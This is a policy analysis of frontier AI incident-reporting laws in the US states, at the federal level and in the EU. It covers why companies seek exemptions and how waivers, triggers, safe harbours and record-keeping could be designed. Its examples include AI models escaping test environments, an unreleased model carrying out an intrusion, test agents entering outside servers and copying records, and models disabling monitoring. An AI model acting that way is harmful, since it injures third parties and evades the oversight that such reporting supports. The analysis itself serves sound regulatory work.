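| US proposal of 2024 | Three trade associations | Fewer reports, more time to answer | Public comments | Trump revoked the order behind the proposal | Quarterly reports on compute and tests, which never began |
| California | Industry opponents, and OpenAI separately | A weaker bill; credit for federal or EU commitments | Public positions and a public letter, but no record of who asked for each change | Narrower triggers, no audits, a limited federal clause | Escapes and weight thefts that injure nobody |
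| New York and Illinois | NetChoice and CCIA | A veto of New York's bill | Public letters | New York adopted most of California's law | Much the same events, which New York's first text covered |
| US federal rules of 2026 | A former White House adviser and, reportedly, two technology executives | No pre-release reviews, even voluntary ones | Private calls, known only from press reports | Shorter reviews | None, because no federal duty existed |
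| EU general-purpose models | Model providers jointly | Less detail, less access for evaluators | A paper marked confidential | The final Code met some of the requests | Unclear, because the Commission need not publish exemption requests |
| EU high-risk systems | Heads of more than 40 companies | A two-year pause | Open letter | A delay of 12 to 16 months | Incident reports until December 2027 |
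| Vehicle crashes | Carmakers' association; Trump's transition team | Less paperwork; abolition | Public letters; a private document that Reuters saw | Less paperwork, but the order survived | Driver-assistance tow-aways and some minor collisions |
| Medical devices | Individual manufacturers | Summaries in place of separate reports | Private | 108 exemptions from 1997, all revoked by 2019 | Details of individual events |

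The eight cases are not independent tests, because CCIA lobbied in three of them and New York took its final definition of an incident from California. No case has a comparison group of similar companies without a reporting duty, the feature that made the stock-market studies persuasive.

Officials also caused some of the largest losses with little documented help from companies. No association asked for Trump's revocation in its comments, the idea for the FDA's summaries came from an official, and the EU's late technical standards were a reason for delay regardless of lobbying.

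### Paperwork or disclosure

If companies sought exemptions to avoid paperwork, small firms would ask most often, because the fixed costs weigh more heavily on them. They would ask for simpler forms and stop seeking exemptions once they got them. If companies sought exemptions to avoid disclosure, the requests would come from the firms with the most to reveal, which would usually be large. Those firms would argue about which events must be reported and who may read the reports, and a simpler form would not satisfy them.

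Small firms hardly appear in the record. SIIA raised the problems of start-ups in 2024 and OpenAI asked California to exempt smaller developers, but no small firm is known to have campaigned for its own relief. Few small firms can afford a training run above 10^26 FLOP, so their absence is weak evidence against the paperwork explanation. The EU's high-risk rules cover many more small firms, and the relief for smaller companies under those rules included simplified documentation, as the paperwork explanation predicts.

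The content of companies' requests is more informative than which companies made them. The comments on the 2024 proposal and the carmakers' letter of 2021 dealt mostly with reporting frequency, deadlines and duplicate reports, all of which take up staff time. The narrower list of incidents that opponents won in California saves hardly any staff time, and reporting computing resources in broad bands, as model providers requested in the EU, would also save hardly any.

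The carmakers' case comes closest to testing whether simpler reporting lowers demand for exemptions. The 2025 amendment reduced their paperwork, yet a year later their association asked NHTSA to end driver-assistance reports altogether. The association cited paperwork for this too, but a request that NHTSA give up most of its data on one technology asks for much more than a longer deadline.

Tesla's redactions are better evidence of concern about disclosure, because requesting them added paperwork that a company concerned only with reporting time would have avoided. The carmakers' association and NHTSA estimate that a confidentiality request takes about as long as the report itself. By those estimates, Tesla roughly doubled its work on nearly every crash in 2025, though standard wording probably made the actual increase smaller.

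The medical device case shows that heavy paperwork can be a sufficient reason for relief, since stapler malfunctions alone would have required thousands of separate reports a year. But if paperwork were the main reason in every case, the companies facing California's one-page form should have objected the least, and they did not.

The arguments companies make in public are a poor guide to their motives, because a company would complain of red tape whether it objected to the work of reporting or to the publicity. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles about four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025 for signs that companies were bending regulation to their own interests, and found 249. Claims that regulation is "red tape" or stifles innovation were among the most common. The researchers chose contested events and were looking for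 capture, so the count does not show how common capture is.

Burden therefore only partly explains why companies seek exemptions. Paperwork explains most requests about reporting schedules and duplicate reports, and regulators usually lost little information by granting them. A wish to avoid disclosure better explains the disputes over what triggers a report and what is made public, where regulators and the public lost more. This last explanation is an inference from what companies asked for, since no company has said it wanted to hide bad news.

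### Developers that asked for rules

Some of the largest developers have supported reporting duties. Anthropic backed SB 53, and OpenAI asked California to extend it and endorsed the Illinois law, which includes audits. Large firms were divided over SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it in 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic first sought changes that softened it, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, said California should probably pass it. Two years later, he was reportedly among those who urged Trump not to sign an order on voluntary reviews, but he denies this.

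The earlier inequality cannot explain this support because it includes only a firm's own costs, not what the firm gains when its rivals face the same duty. A developer that already investigates incidents and publishes safety frameworks would spend little to comply with a law that requires both, while a less careful rival would spend more. The support could also be sincere, or an attempt to shape rules that a firm expects anyway. OpenAI made its request to California a month after the Hugging Face breach, when tougher rules were likely with or without it.

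Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked outsiders about such motives in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and civil society, and contacted no employees of general-purpose model developers. A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want the law to match what they already do, so that competitors have to catch up. But only three interviews touched on using AI rules to hold back competitors, and in one of them an economist said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

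Most interviewees worried more about weak rules than strict ones, giving examples such as exemptions for particular companies and higher compute thresholds. Two independently mentioned Mistral, a French developer. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the company and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted it. This is the study's clearest example of private lobbying over an AI law, though it concerned the Act's obligations in general and not its reporting duties.

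Wei and colleagues also noted that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, outsiders can infer little from a public endorsement about what a company says in meetings. However, most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy. The interviews took place before any of the frontier reporting laws existed, so they show what informed outsiders expected, not what companies later did.

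### Why lobbying totals cannot settle the question

Spending on AI lobbying has grown quickly. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter.

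Even the basic lobbying figures are uncertain. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) puts the sum of the three companies' own declarations at $5.79 million, not the $7.5 million in its title. It attributes the gap to Nvidia using a tax-law definition of lobbying while the other two use the definition in the lobbying statute. The different definitions make Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the others, but they don't explain why two totals for the same companies and quarter differ by $1.7 million.

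A precise lobbying total would not help much in estimating what a company spends on reporting rules, because it covers everything the company lobbies on. Anthropic's declaration listed children's online safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI lobbied on copyright as well as the oversight of models, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that the lobbying was as much about winning a favourable industrial policy as about deterring regulation. OpenAI spent $1.53 million in the third quarter, and the share that concerned reporting could be anything from almost nothing to most of it.

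The federal totals also leave out lobbying in Sacramento, Albany, Springfield and Brussels, where lawmakers wrote the frontier reporting duties. A company could have spent heavily to narrow SB 53 without adding to its federal total.

Lobbying totals also don't show which side a company was on. Anthropic helped fund a group that supported Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's law, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Election spending totals have the same problem. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterms, but the donors include both OpenAI's president and Anthropic, who backed opposing sides in the Bores race.

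Campaigns that state their aim are better evidence. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Build American AI, an affiliate of the super PAC that opposed Bores, announced $10 million of advertising for a single federal law that would override state AI laws. But such a law could remove far more than reporting duties, so even this campaign does not show opposition to those duties in particular.

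### What companies put in public comments

Comments on proposed rules are more useful than spending totals because they state a position and the reasons for it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from US federal agencies. They removed mass mailings and attachments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources these comments cited and checked its output against documents they had labelled by hand.

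A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. University and civil society comments of the same length cited more than twice as many, and trade association comments cited 1.7 times as many. Trade associations cited legal sources at over three times the rate of businesses, but cited research no more often. The results are evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in their comments, and Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not capture AI policy through comments alone.

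The study counts citations but does not assess their quality or whether they changed a rule. A company may also cite little because the relevant facts, such as the hours its staff would spend on a report, exist only in its own records, in which case its comment has to supply them. The associations that disputed Commerce's 2024 estimate did not supply such facts, so officials had no better number to use.

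Changing a rule through comments is also difficult. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. A company that expects this has a reason to meet officials in person, which leaves less of a record.

### Five tests of oversight

The effect of relief depends on what officials can no longer do, whatever the motive for it. A reporting system has to pass five tests, and each form of relief tends to hurt its performance on one more than on the others.

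| Test | Question | Relief that harms it most | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Do the riskiest firms, models and events fall under the duty? | Higher thresholds, class exemptions, narrower triggers | California need not hear of an escape that injures nobody |
| Timeliness | Do reports arrive while officials can still act? | Postponements, longer deadlines, less frequent filing | EU hiring tools owe no incident reports until December 2027 |
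| Content | Do reports explain what happened? | Summaries, broad bands in place of figures | Spreadsheets replaced individual accounts of stapler failures |
| Verification | Can anyone check the reports? | Redaction, loss of audits, self-declared exemptions | Researchers cannot tell from Tesla's redacted reports who caused a crash |
| Follow-up | Do officials act on what they learn? | Deemed compliance, non-enforcement | Illinois could receive no incident reports under a federal standard |

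Narrower reporting triggers are the most damaging for AI. A postponed duty eventually starts, and readers of a redacted report can at least see that something is missing. If a developer's model escapes in a way that falls outside the trigger, officials receive no report and may never learn of the escape. Secret waivers can also hide incidents from outsiders, as they hid stapler failures from surgeons who were looking for them.

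Officials can also fail the last test when they have the reports, as the FDA did with staplers.

Gaps in coverage can exist without any lobbying as well. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared how four sets of rules treat models that a company uses only internally. They read the texts of the EU rules, SB 53, New York's law and a federal bill as these stood in January 2026, and found three weaknesses:

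- Scope. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.
- Change over time. A company might assess a model in January, train it further every day in February and connect it to new tools. By March it could be much more capable, but the company decides whether any of the changes is large enough to disclose.
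- Information. Regulators receive summaries of internal risks, not the underlying test data. In the EU, detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market.

Another problem with the federal bill is that officials would have to know a developer had a model worth examining before they could use the bill's power to demand the developer's code and model weights. New York's register of large developers partly solves this, but it lists companies, not their internal models.

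Kwon and Casper studied legal texts, so their work does not show how often companies use these gaps. Their comparison also predates the Illinois law, with its audits, and the Commission's enforcement powers. The Hugging Face breach supports their main concern, because an unreleased model carried out most of the attack. It is also an exception to their claim that internal models give outsiders no signals, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. A model that misbehaves without leaving its developer's systems would give outsiders no such warning.

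### When relief improves oversight

The best argument for exemptions is that officials have limited time to read reports. Suppose an office can read 500 reports a year and receives 2,000, of which 20 describe serious events. If it picks reports at random, it will read about five of the serious ones. If an exemption removes 1,500 reports, including four serious ones by mistake, the office can read all 500 that remain. It will then read 16 serious reports, about three times as many as before.

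The result depends on the office having too much to read. If the same office received 80 reports, it could read them all, and any exemption that removed a serious report would be a pure loss. Frontier AI looks much more like this second case, because few companies owe reports and those companies have few serious incidents to describe. The possibility that companies flood officials with information came up in only one of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. A much wider definition of an incident could change this by increasing the number of reports.

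Regulators can also reduce the reporting burden without losing information, as NHTSA did when it ended duplicate crash reports. Its decision to stop requiring reports of some minor collisions was riskier, but it was based on years of reading such reports. The states that require AI incident reports have less than a year of experience, or none, with which to judge which reports they could drop.

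## Design choices that limit exemption-seeking

The design of a reporting duty affects how much a firm gains from an exemption and how easily officials can grant one. Three documents advise governments on designing these duties for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the working group's principles behind SB 53. The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues covers how California should implement that law. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the think tank GovAI, makes seven recommendations in response to the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. All three are mainly about getting governments better information, so the effects of their advice on lobbying are inferred here from the theory and the eight cases.

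### Which developers to cover

If a reporting duty applies only to a few large developers, small firms don't need exemptions. The duty works best if it applies to the developer and covers every model the developer trains. Suppose a company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then a smaller coding model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company is a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law's incident categories refer to frontier models. If the smaller model escapes its test environment, the company can argue that it doesn't have to report the incident. A duty that depends on the model also lets a company seek relief for each new model, as Article 52 of the EU AI Act allows.

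Narrow coverage makes requests for special treatment easier to notice because there are few firms to watch. But it does not reduce a large developer's wish to avoid disclosure, and a handful of large firms can organise easily.

Bommasani and colleagues are wary of thresholds based on company size. They warn that these could miss companies like DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with influential models, and catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. They also don't want governments to rely on training compute alone, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of compute can produce. They suggest using it as a simple first filter. A regulator could follow this advice by using compute to identify developers, then adding any smaller company whose models prove dangerous in tests. But each addition would single out one company, which would have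 a strong incentive to contest the decision.

The regulator needs a list of who is covered. Kwon and Casper point out that SB 53 has no registration requirement and relies on officials to identify covered developers. Citing an earlier New York rule on AI, Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many conclude that it doesn't.

### Triggers that logs can settle

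Reporting triggers based on observable events leave developers less room to exempt themselves than triggers that require judgment. A developer's logs can usually show whether an AI agent entered a computer system that the developer does not control, but the developer makes the first judgment about whether a model's deception "materially increased catastrophic risk." *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that in California the wording of the deception clause can decide whether an event that has not yet caused harm is reportable. A developer that reads the clause narrowly gets much the same relief as a waiver without having to request one. To get relief from an observable trigger, it has to persuade a legislature or an agency to change the rule, which usually leaves a record.

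GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, also counts near misses as incidents. Reporting near misses might make each report less damaging to the developer, because a report would no longer always mean a disaster, and one more escape would attract less attention if ten developers each reported several a month. No AI regime has run long enough to test this.

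Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have made useful reports hard to find. Agencies would then review the reports regularly and widen the criteria, possibly under their own authority. California started with a narrow list of incidents, but the agency responsible for updating the definitions can only recommend changes to the legislature in an annual report, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out. Starting narrow makes sense if the list is easy to widen, but in California developers can fight any bill that would widen it.

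The events of 2026 support GovAI's position. According to its brief, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the hacked companies and AI developers' announcements, rather than from mandatory reports.

Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing a model sufficiently before release and publishing a summary of the results. This idea looks worse after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three intrusions, which happened during tests. An exemption for thorough testers could have covered the companies whose tests went wrong.

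### A short first report that several authorities accept

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the main American attempt to make one report serve several agencies. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, when hackers attack them. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, a company would have 72 hours to report after it reasonably believes a substantial incident has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. It would update its report as it learned more. A company that had already reported to another federal agency would not have to report again if that agency had an information-sharing agreement with CISA.

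For AI, a one-page form could go through a single portal to California, New York and both Illinois offices. It should ask separately when the event happened, when the developer noticed and when it told the victim. Hoefer identifies at least three clocks in the case of the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, and a single "incident date" would hide most of the delay between these events. Each authority should keep its own copy, so that relief granted by one would not stop the others from receiving reports.

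This design gives developers less reason to seek exemptions because of paperwork or a patchwork of state rules. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that the cost of reporting on internal models will fall mostly at the start, when a developer has to inventory those models and set up a reporting process. The paper did not measure those costs, but if it is right, a waiver granted in the third year would save little work. A developer that still wanted one would more likely be worried about disclosure than about paperwork.

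CIRCIA's reporting rule is badly delayed. President Biden signed the law in March 2022, and CISA proposed the rule two years later. The final version was due in autumn 2025, but CISA reopened the rule for comment in February 2026 (Wiley, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Commenters had complained that the rule covered too many companies, would flood CISA with minor reports, collected sensitive information from victims, and did little to fit in with existing duties. For example, cleared defence contractors already report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and listed companies must file disclosures with the SEC (Mondaq, *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*).

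CISA missed another target for its CIRCIA incident reporting rule in September 2026 and sent the rule to the White House budget office on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the rule fit existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). The rule was still under review on 10 November.

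More than four and a half years after CIRCIA became law, no company has had to file a report under it. One likely reason is its breadth, since CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 entities. A frontier AI reporting duty with perhaps ten filers should be easier to coordinate. Even so, legislators should let the duty start while agencies are still negotiating a shared form, because waiting for the form would relieve every company of reporting without any of them requesting an exemption.

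Short forms also tend to get longer. While the CIRCIA mandate is pending, CISA has added questions about attackers' techniques to its current incident form, based on the public MITRE ATT&CK catalogue (Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Questions this detailed belong in the later reports, because they would make the first one take longer than its deadline allows.

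### Waivers that leave a record

The stapler waivers did so much damage because surgeons could not tell which devices they covered or how many failures they hid. A law can allow waivers and still prevent most of that harm if it sets four conditions:

- The authority publishes the company's name and the reasons for the waiver before it takes effect.
- The waiver expires after a fixed period, and renewal requires new evidence.
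- The company keeps filing a count of the events that the waiver covers.
- The waiver lapses automatically if that count passes a stated limit.

Suppose a developer's test agents open outside websites without permission about 40 times a month, always harmlessly. The developer asks to stop reporting each case. The authority grants a one-year waiver, publishes its reasons and sets a limit of 80 cases a month. In the seventh month the developer reports a total of 95, so the waiver ends and individual reports resume. Officials learn that something has changed without reading about 40 nearly identical forms every month.

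Publishing exemptions discourages companies from requesting them, because rivals and journalists can question the reasons. It also removes the kind of sales advantage that the stapler waivers offered. Requiring exempt companies to report a count of incidents reduces what they gain from an exemption, and the FDA's companion reports are the best evidence that this requirement adds little burden.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows a related idea from bank regulation for setting safety requirements. Officials keep their discretion but must publicly explain each decision relative to a standard numerical reference point. For waivers, the reference point could be the number of events a developer reported in the previous year. Writing these explanations would take officials' time, and some would have to omit technical details that could help an attacker.

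### What a safe harbour should protect

Aviation has the longest experience of protecting people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so the reports go to an agency that does not punish anyone. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its database. The FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement, and it waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and nobody can claim it within five years of an earlier violation.

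The system has collected more than two million reports, which suggests that people will report errors when doing so is safe, but it has no comparison group to show how many would have reported without protection. Bommasani and colleagues use it as an example of confidential reporting, and recommend safe harbours or other incentives because companies and professionals often fail to report even when the law requires it.

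AI developers differ from pilots in two ways. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but a description of an incident at one of ten frontier developers would often identify the company. The FAA also controls the penalty pilots fear most, losing their licence, whereas an AI developer mostly risks losing customers, being sued and facing new laws.

A confidential channel for individual engineers would be closer to the aviation model. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on any investigation, but reports made through it go to the company. An engineer could also use the state's portal.

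GovAI recommends pilot schemes for safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues for protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. A developer that stopped reporting would lose the rest of its deposit without a lawsuit.

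A safe harbour should be narrow. It makes sense to stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence and to reduce the fine for whatever the report reveals. The safe harbour should not cover the underlying logs, victims' claims, false or late reports, or deliberate misconduct, or stop officials from acting against a continuing danger. By this standard, Moran's bill in Congress protects developers too much, and the federal relief announced in November most likely protects them too little.

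Even under a narrow safe harbour, a victim may lose the clearest account of what went wrong and have to reconstruct it from other evidence, which is tolerable only if that evidence still exists.

### Records, investigators and other witnesses

GovAI recommends rules on which data developers must preserve, independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and better ways to trace an AI agent to its developer. Better tracing might have exposed the RubyGems incident sooner. CIRCIA offers a model for preserving data. Its proposed rule would make companies keep incident data for two years, and CISA could subpoena companies that do not report (Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

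Measures that give the regulator other sources of information weaken a developer's motive to avoid disclosure, because they make silence riskier and a waiver less valuable. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, and Bommasani and colleagues favour combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from others. A developer that is exempt from reporting still cannot stop a hacked company from writing to the state.

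The Carnegie report and GovAI differ in emphasis. In the Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues would trust companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. They also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. GovAI asks for outsiders to investigate the worst incidents. The Hugging Face breach supports GovAI's position, because EU rules do not require an independent investigation and the limited voluntary ones that followed left important questions open.

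Developers seem to resist outside checks more than paperwork. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that a proposed duty to use outside evaluators met "fierce opposition" in New York and was dropped from the final law, as was California's audit requirement. Of the bills the paper compared, the stricter ones failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement, but it does not cover incident reports. A legislature that insists on independent investigators may therefore lose the whole bill. If it can win only investigators or a duty to preserve records, the records duty is the better choice because it is cheaper and less intrusive.

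GovAI also proposes requiring developers to plan fixes, check whether they were made, and share lessons across the industry. Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement.

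### Thresholds, fees and meetings

Thresholds in a statute go out of date, and firms can lobby whenever the legislature reopens the statute. An agency that can change them by regulation can act sooner than a legislature. It should be able to move them in both directions, unlike the Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act, which could only raise them. Bommasani and colleagues would also let regulators replace training compute as the measure if it stops being useful. Mehta adds that companies can plan releases around a fixed threshold and that a moving one is harder to game. But every review gives firms another chance to ask for a higher threshold, so reviews should come at set intervals, and regulators should publish the reasons for each decision.

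Fees from the covered developers can pay for staff to read the reports, which removes the FDA's reason for accepting spreadsheets. The statute should fix the fee formula so that negotiations over fees cannot turn into negotiations over relief, as they did for device makers. The money also has to reach the office that handles the reports. California's November proposals include a surcharge on what developers pay auditors, but according to CalMatters the surcharge would fund a public computing service.

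Officials should also record which companies they meet about reporting rules and what the companies ask for. In several of the eight cases, such a log would have made it possible to tell a documented request from a guess about influence. The White House budget office already publishes a list of outsiders' meetings about rules under review. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* advertises the CIRCIA review as a chance for last-minute lobbying, so the list should show who used that chance. A log would miss informal phone calls, and it may push some conversations out of the office.

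Mehta also recommends a cooling-off period before officials can join AI laboratories, but strict limits on such moves would make it harder for governments to hire the few people who understand the subject. In this small field, one writer of the Carnegie report has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. None of these moves suggests misconduct.

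### One incident under two regimes

An invented case shows how the choices work together. On 1 March, an agent that a frontier developer is testing finds a password in a file, uses it to enter a small payroll company's servers and copies 3,000 customer records. An automatic alert appears in the developer's logs. An engineer confirms the intrusion on 2 March, which is day 1. Nobody is hurt, and the cleanup will cost the payroll company $400,000.

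Under the loose regime, developers report only deaths, injuries or damage above $1 billion, and may delete their logs. Under the tight regime, they must report any entry into an outside system within 72 hours of discovery, send details within two weeks and preserve the logs.

| | What the regulator knows under the loose regime | What the regulator knows under the tight regime |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Nothing. | Nothing about the intrusion, but a register shows that the company develops frontier models. |
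| Day 15 | Nothing. The developer's lawyers have decided that it owes no report. | The first report, on day 4, gave the dates and the system entered. The second, on day 14, explained the stolen password and counted the copied records. |
| Day 60 | What the newspapers print. The payroll company found the intrusion on day 50, but the developer had deleted its logs on day 30 and can't say whether other companies were affected. | An independent investigator has read the logs and found two earlier alerts that nobody followed up. Other developers have received a warning about the weakness. |

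The tight regime lets officials find out later whether the intrusion was the only one. It doesn't help the regulator on day 1, and the payroll company still loses its data.

The loose regime imposes no duty to report, so it also depends on the developer choosing to do so. Suppose the news would cost the developer $20 million however it came out, and outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of tracing the attack by day 60. Staying silent would then cost an average of $2 million, compared with $20 million for reporting.

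Under the tight regime, a fine of $1 million a day would reach $56 million by day 60, bringing the developer's total loss to $76 million if someone discovers the intrusion. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, staying silent would cost an average of $7.6 million, which is less than the $20 million cost of reporting. A safe harbour that saved the developer $8 million would cut the cost of reporting to $12 million, but staying silent would still cost less. If an auditor also checked one alert in five, the chance of discovery would rise to 28 percent, and staying silent would cost an average of about $21 million. The developer would then do better to report, even without the safe harbour. With other numbers, the safe harbour could make reporting the less expensive choice.

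### Trivial reports, stolen secrets and sensible exceptions

A wider trigger would bring in more trivial reports, but volume also depends on the number of filers. If ten developers each sent 200 reports a year and an official spent half an hour on each, reading them would take 1,000 hours, or half of one person's working year. If each of CIRCIA's 316,000 entities sent a single report, reading them would take about 80 people a full year. The number of AI reports could still grow quickly as developers run more agents. Monthly counts for minor events would keep the reading manageable, and developers should have to file individual reports only when a model gets outside the company's systems or disables its monitoring. This would also limit the defensive over-reporting that Takáts described among banks.

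A collection of incident reports would attract thieves, because it would describe weaknesses that developers may not have fixed. Mehta recommends collecting evidence about capabilities and security, and leaving out model weights, user data and commercially sensitive internals. Developers can keep the logs until an investigator needs them, and the first report can name the affected system without explaining how to break into it.

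Officials could also misuse the reports, for example to punish a company that has fallen out of political favour. Mehta proposes limits on how officials may use the data, penalties for breaking those limits, and a sunset clause that makes the legislature renew the whole system periodically. The sunset clause would undermine the rest of the design, because a firm that wanted relief would only have to block the renewal, which is much easier than repealing a law. Expiry dates should apply to waivers rather than to the reporting duty. Limits on data use and the right to go to court are safer protections against misuse, though they would leave companies more exposed than a sunset clause would if a hostile government ignored them.

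Strict rules can also block exceptions that make sense. The police may ask a company to keep an investigation quiet, or an attack may occupy all the staff who would write the report. The law could let a developer claim one automatic extension of a few days by filing a one-line notice. For lasting problems, such as thousands of identical minor events, the regulator could create a class exemption by regulation, which would help every developer equally, so none could gain an advantage by lobbying for it. Some developers with a good case would still wait weeks for an answer and have to keep sending one-page reports in the meantime.
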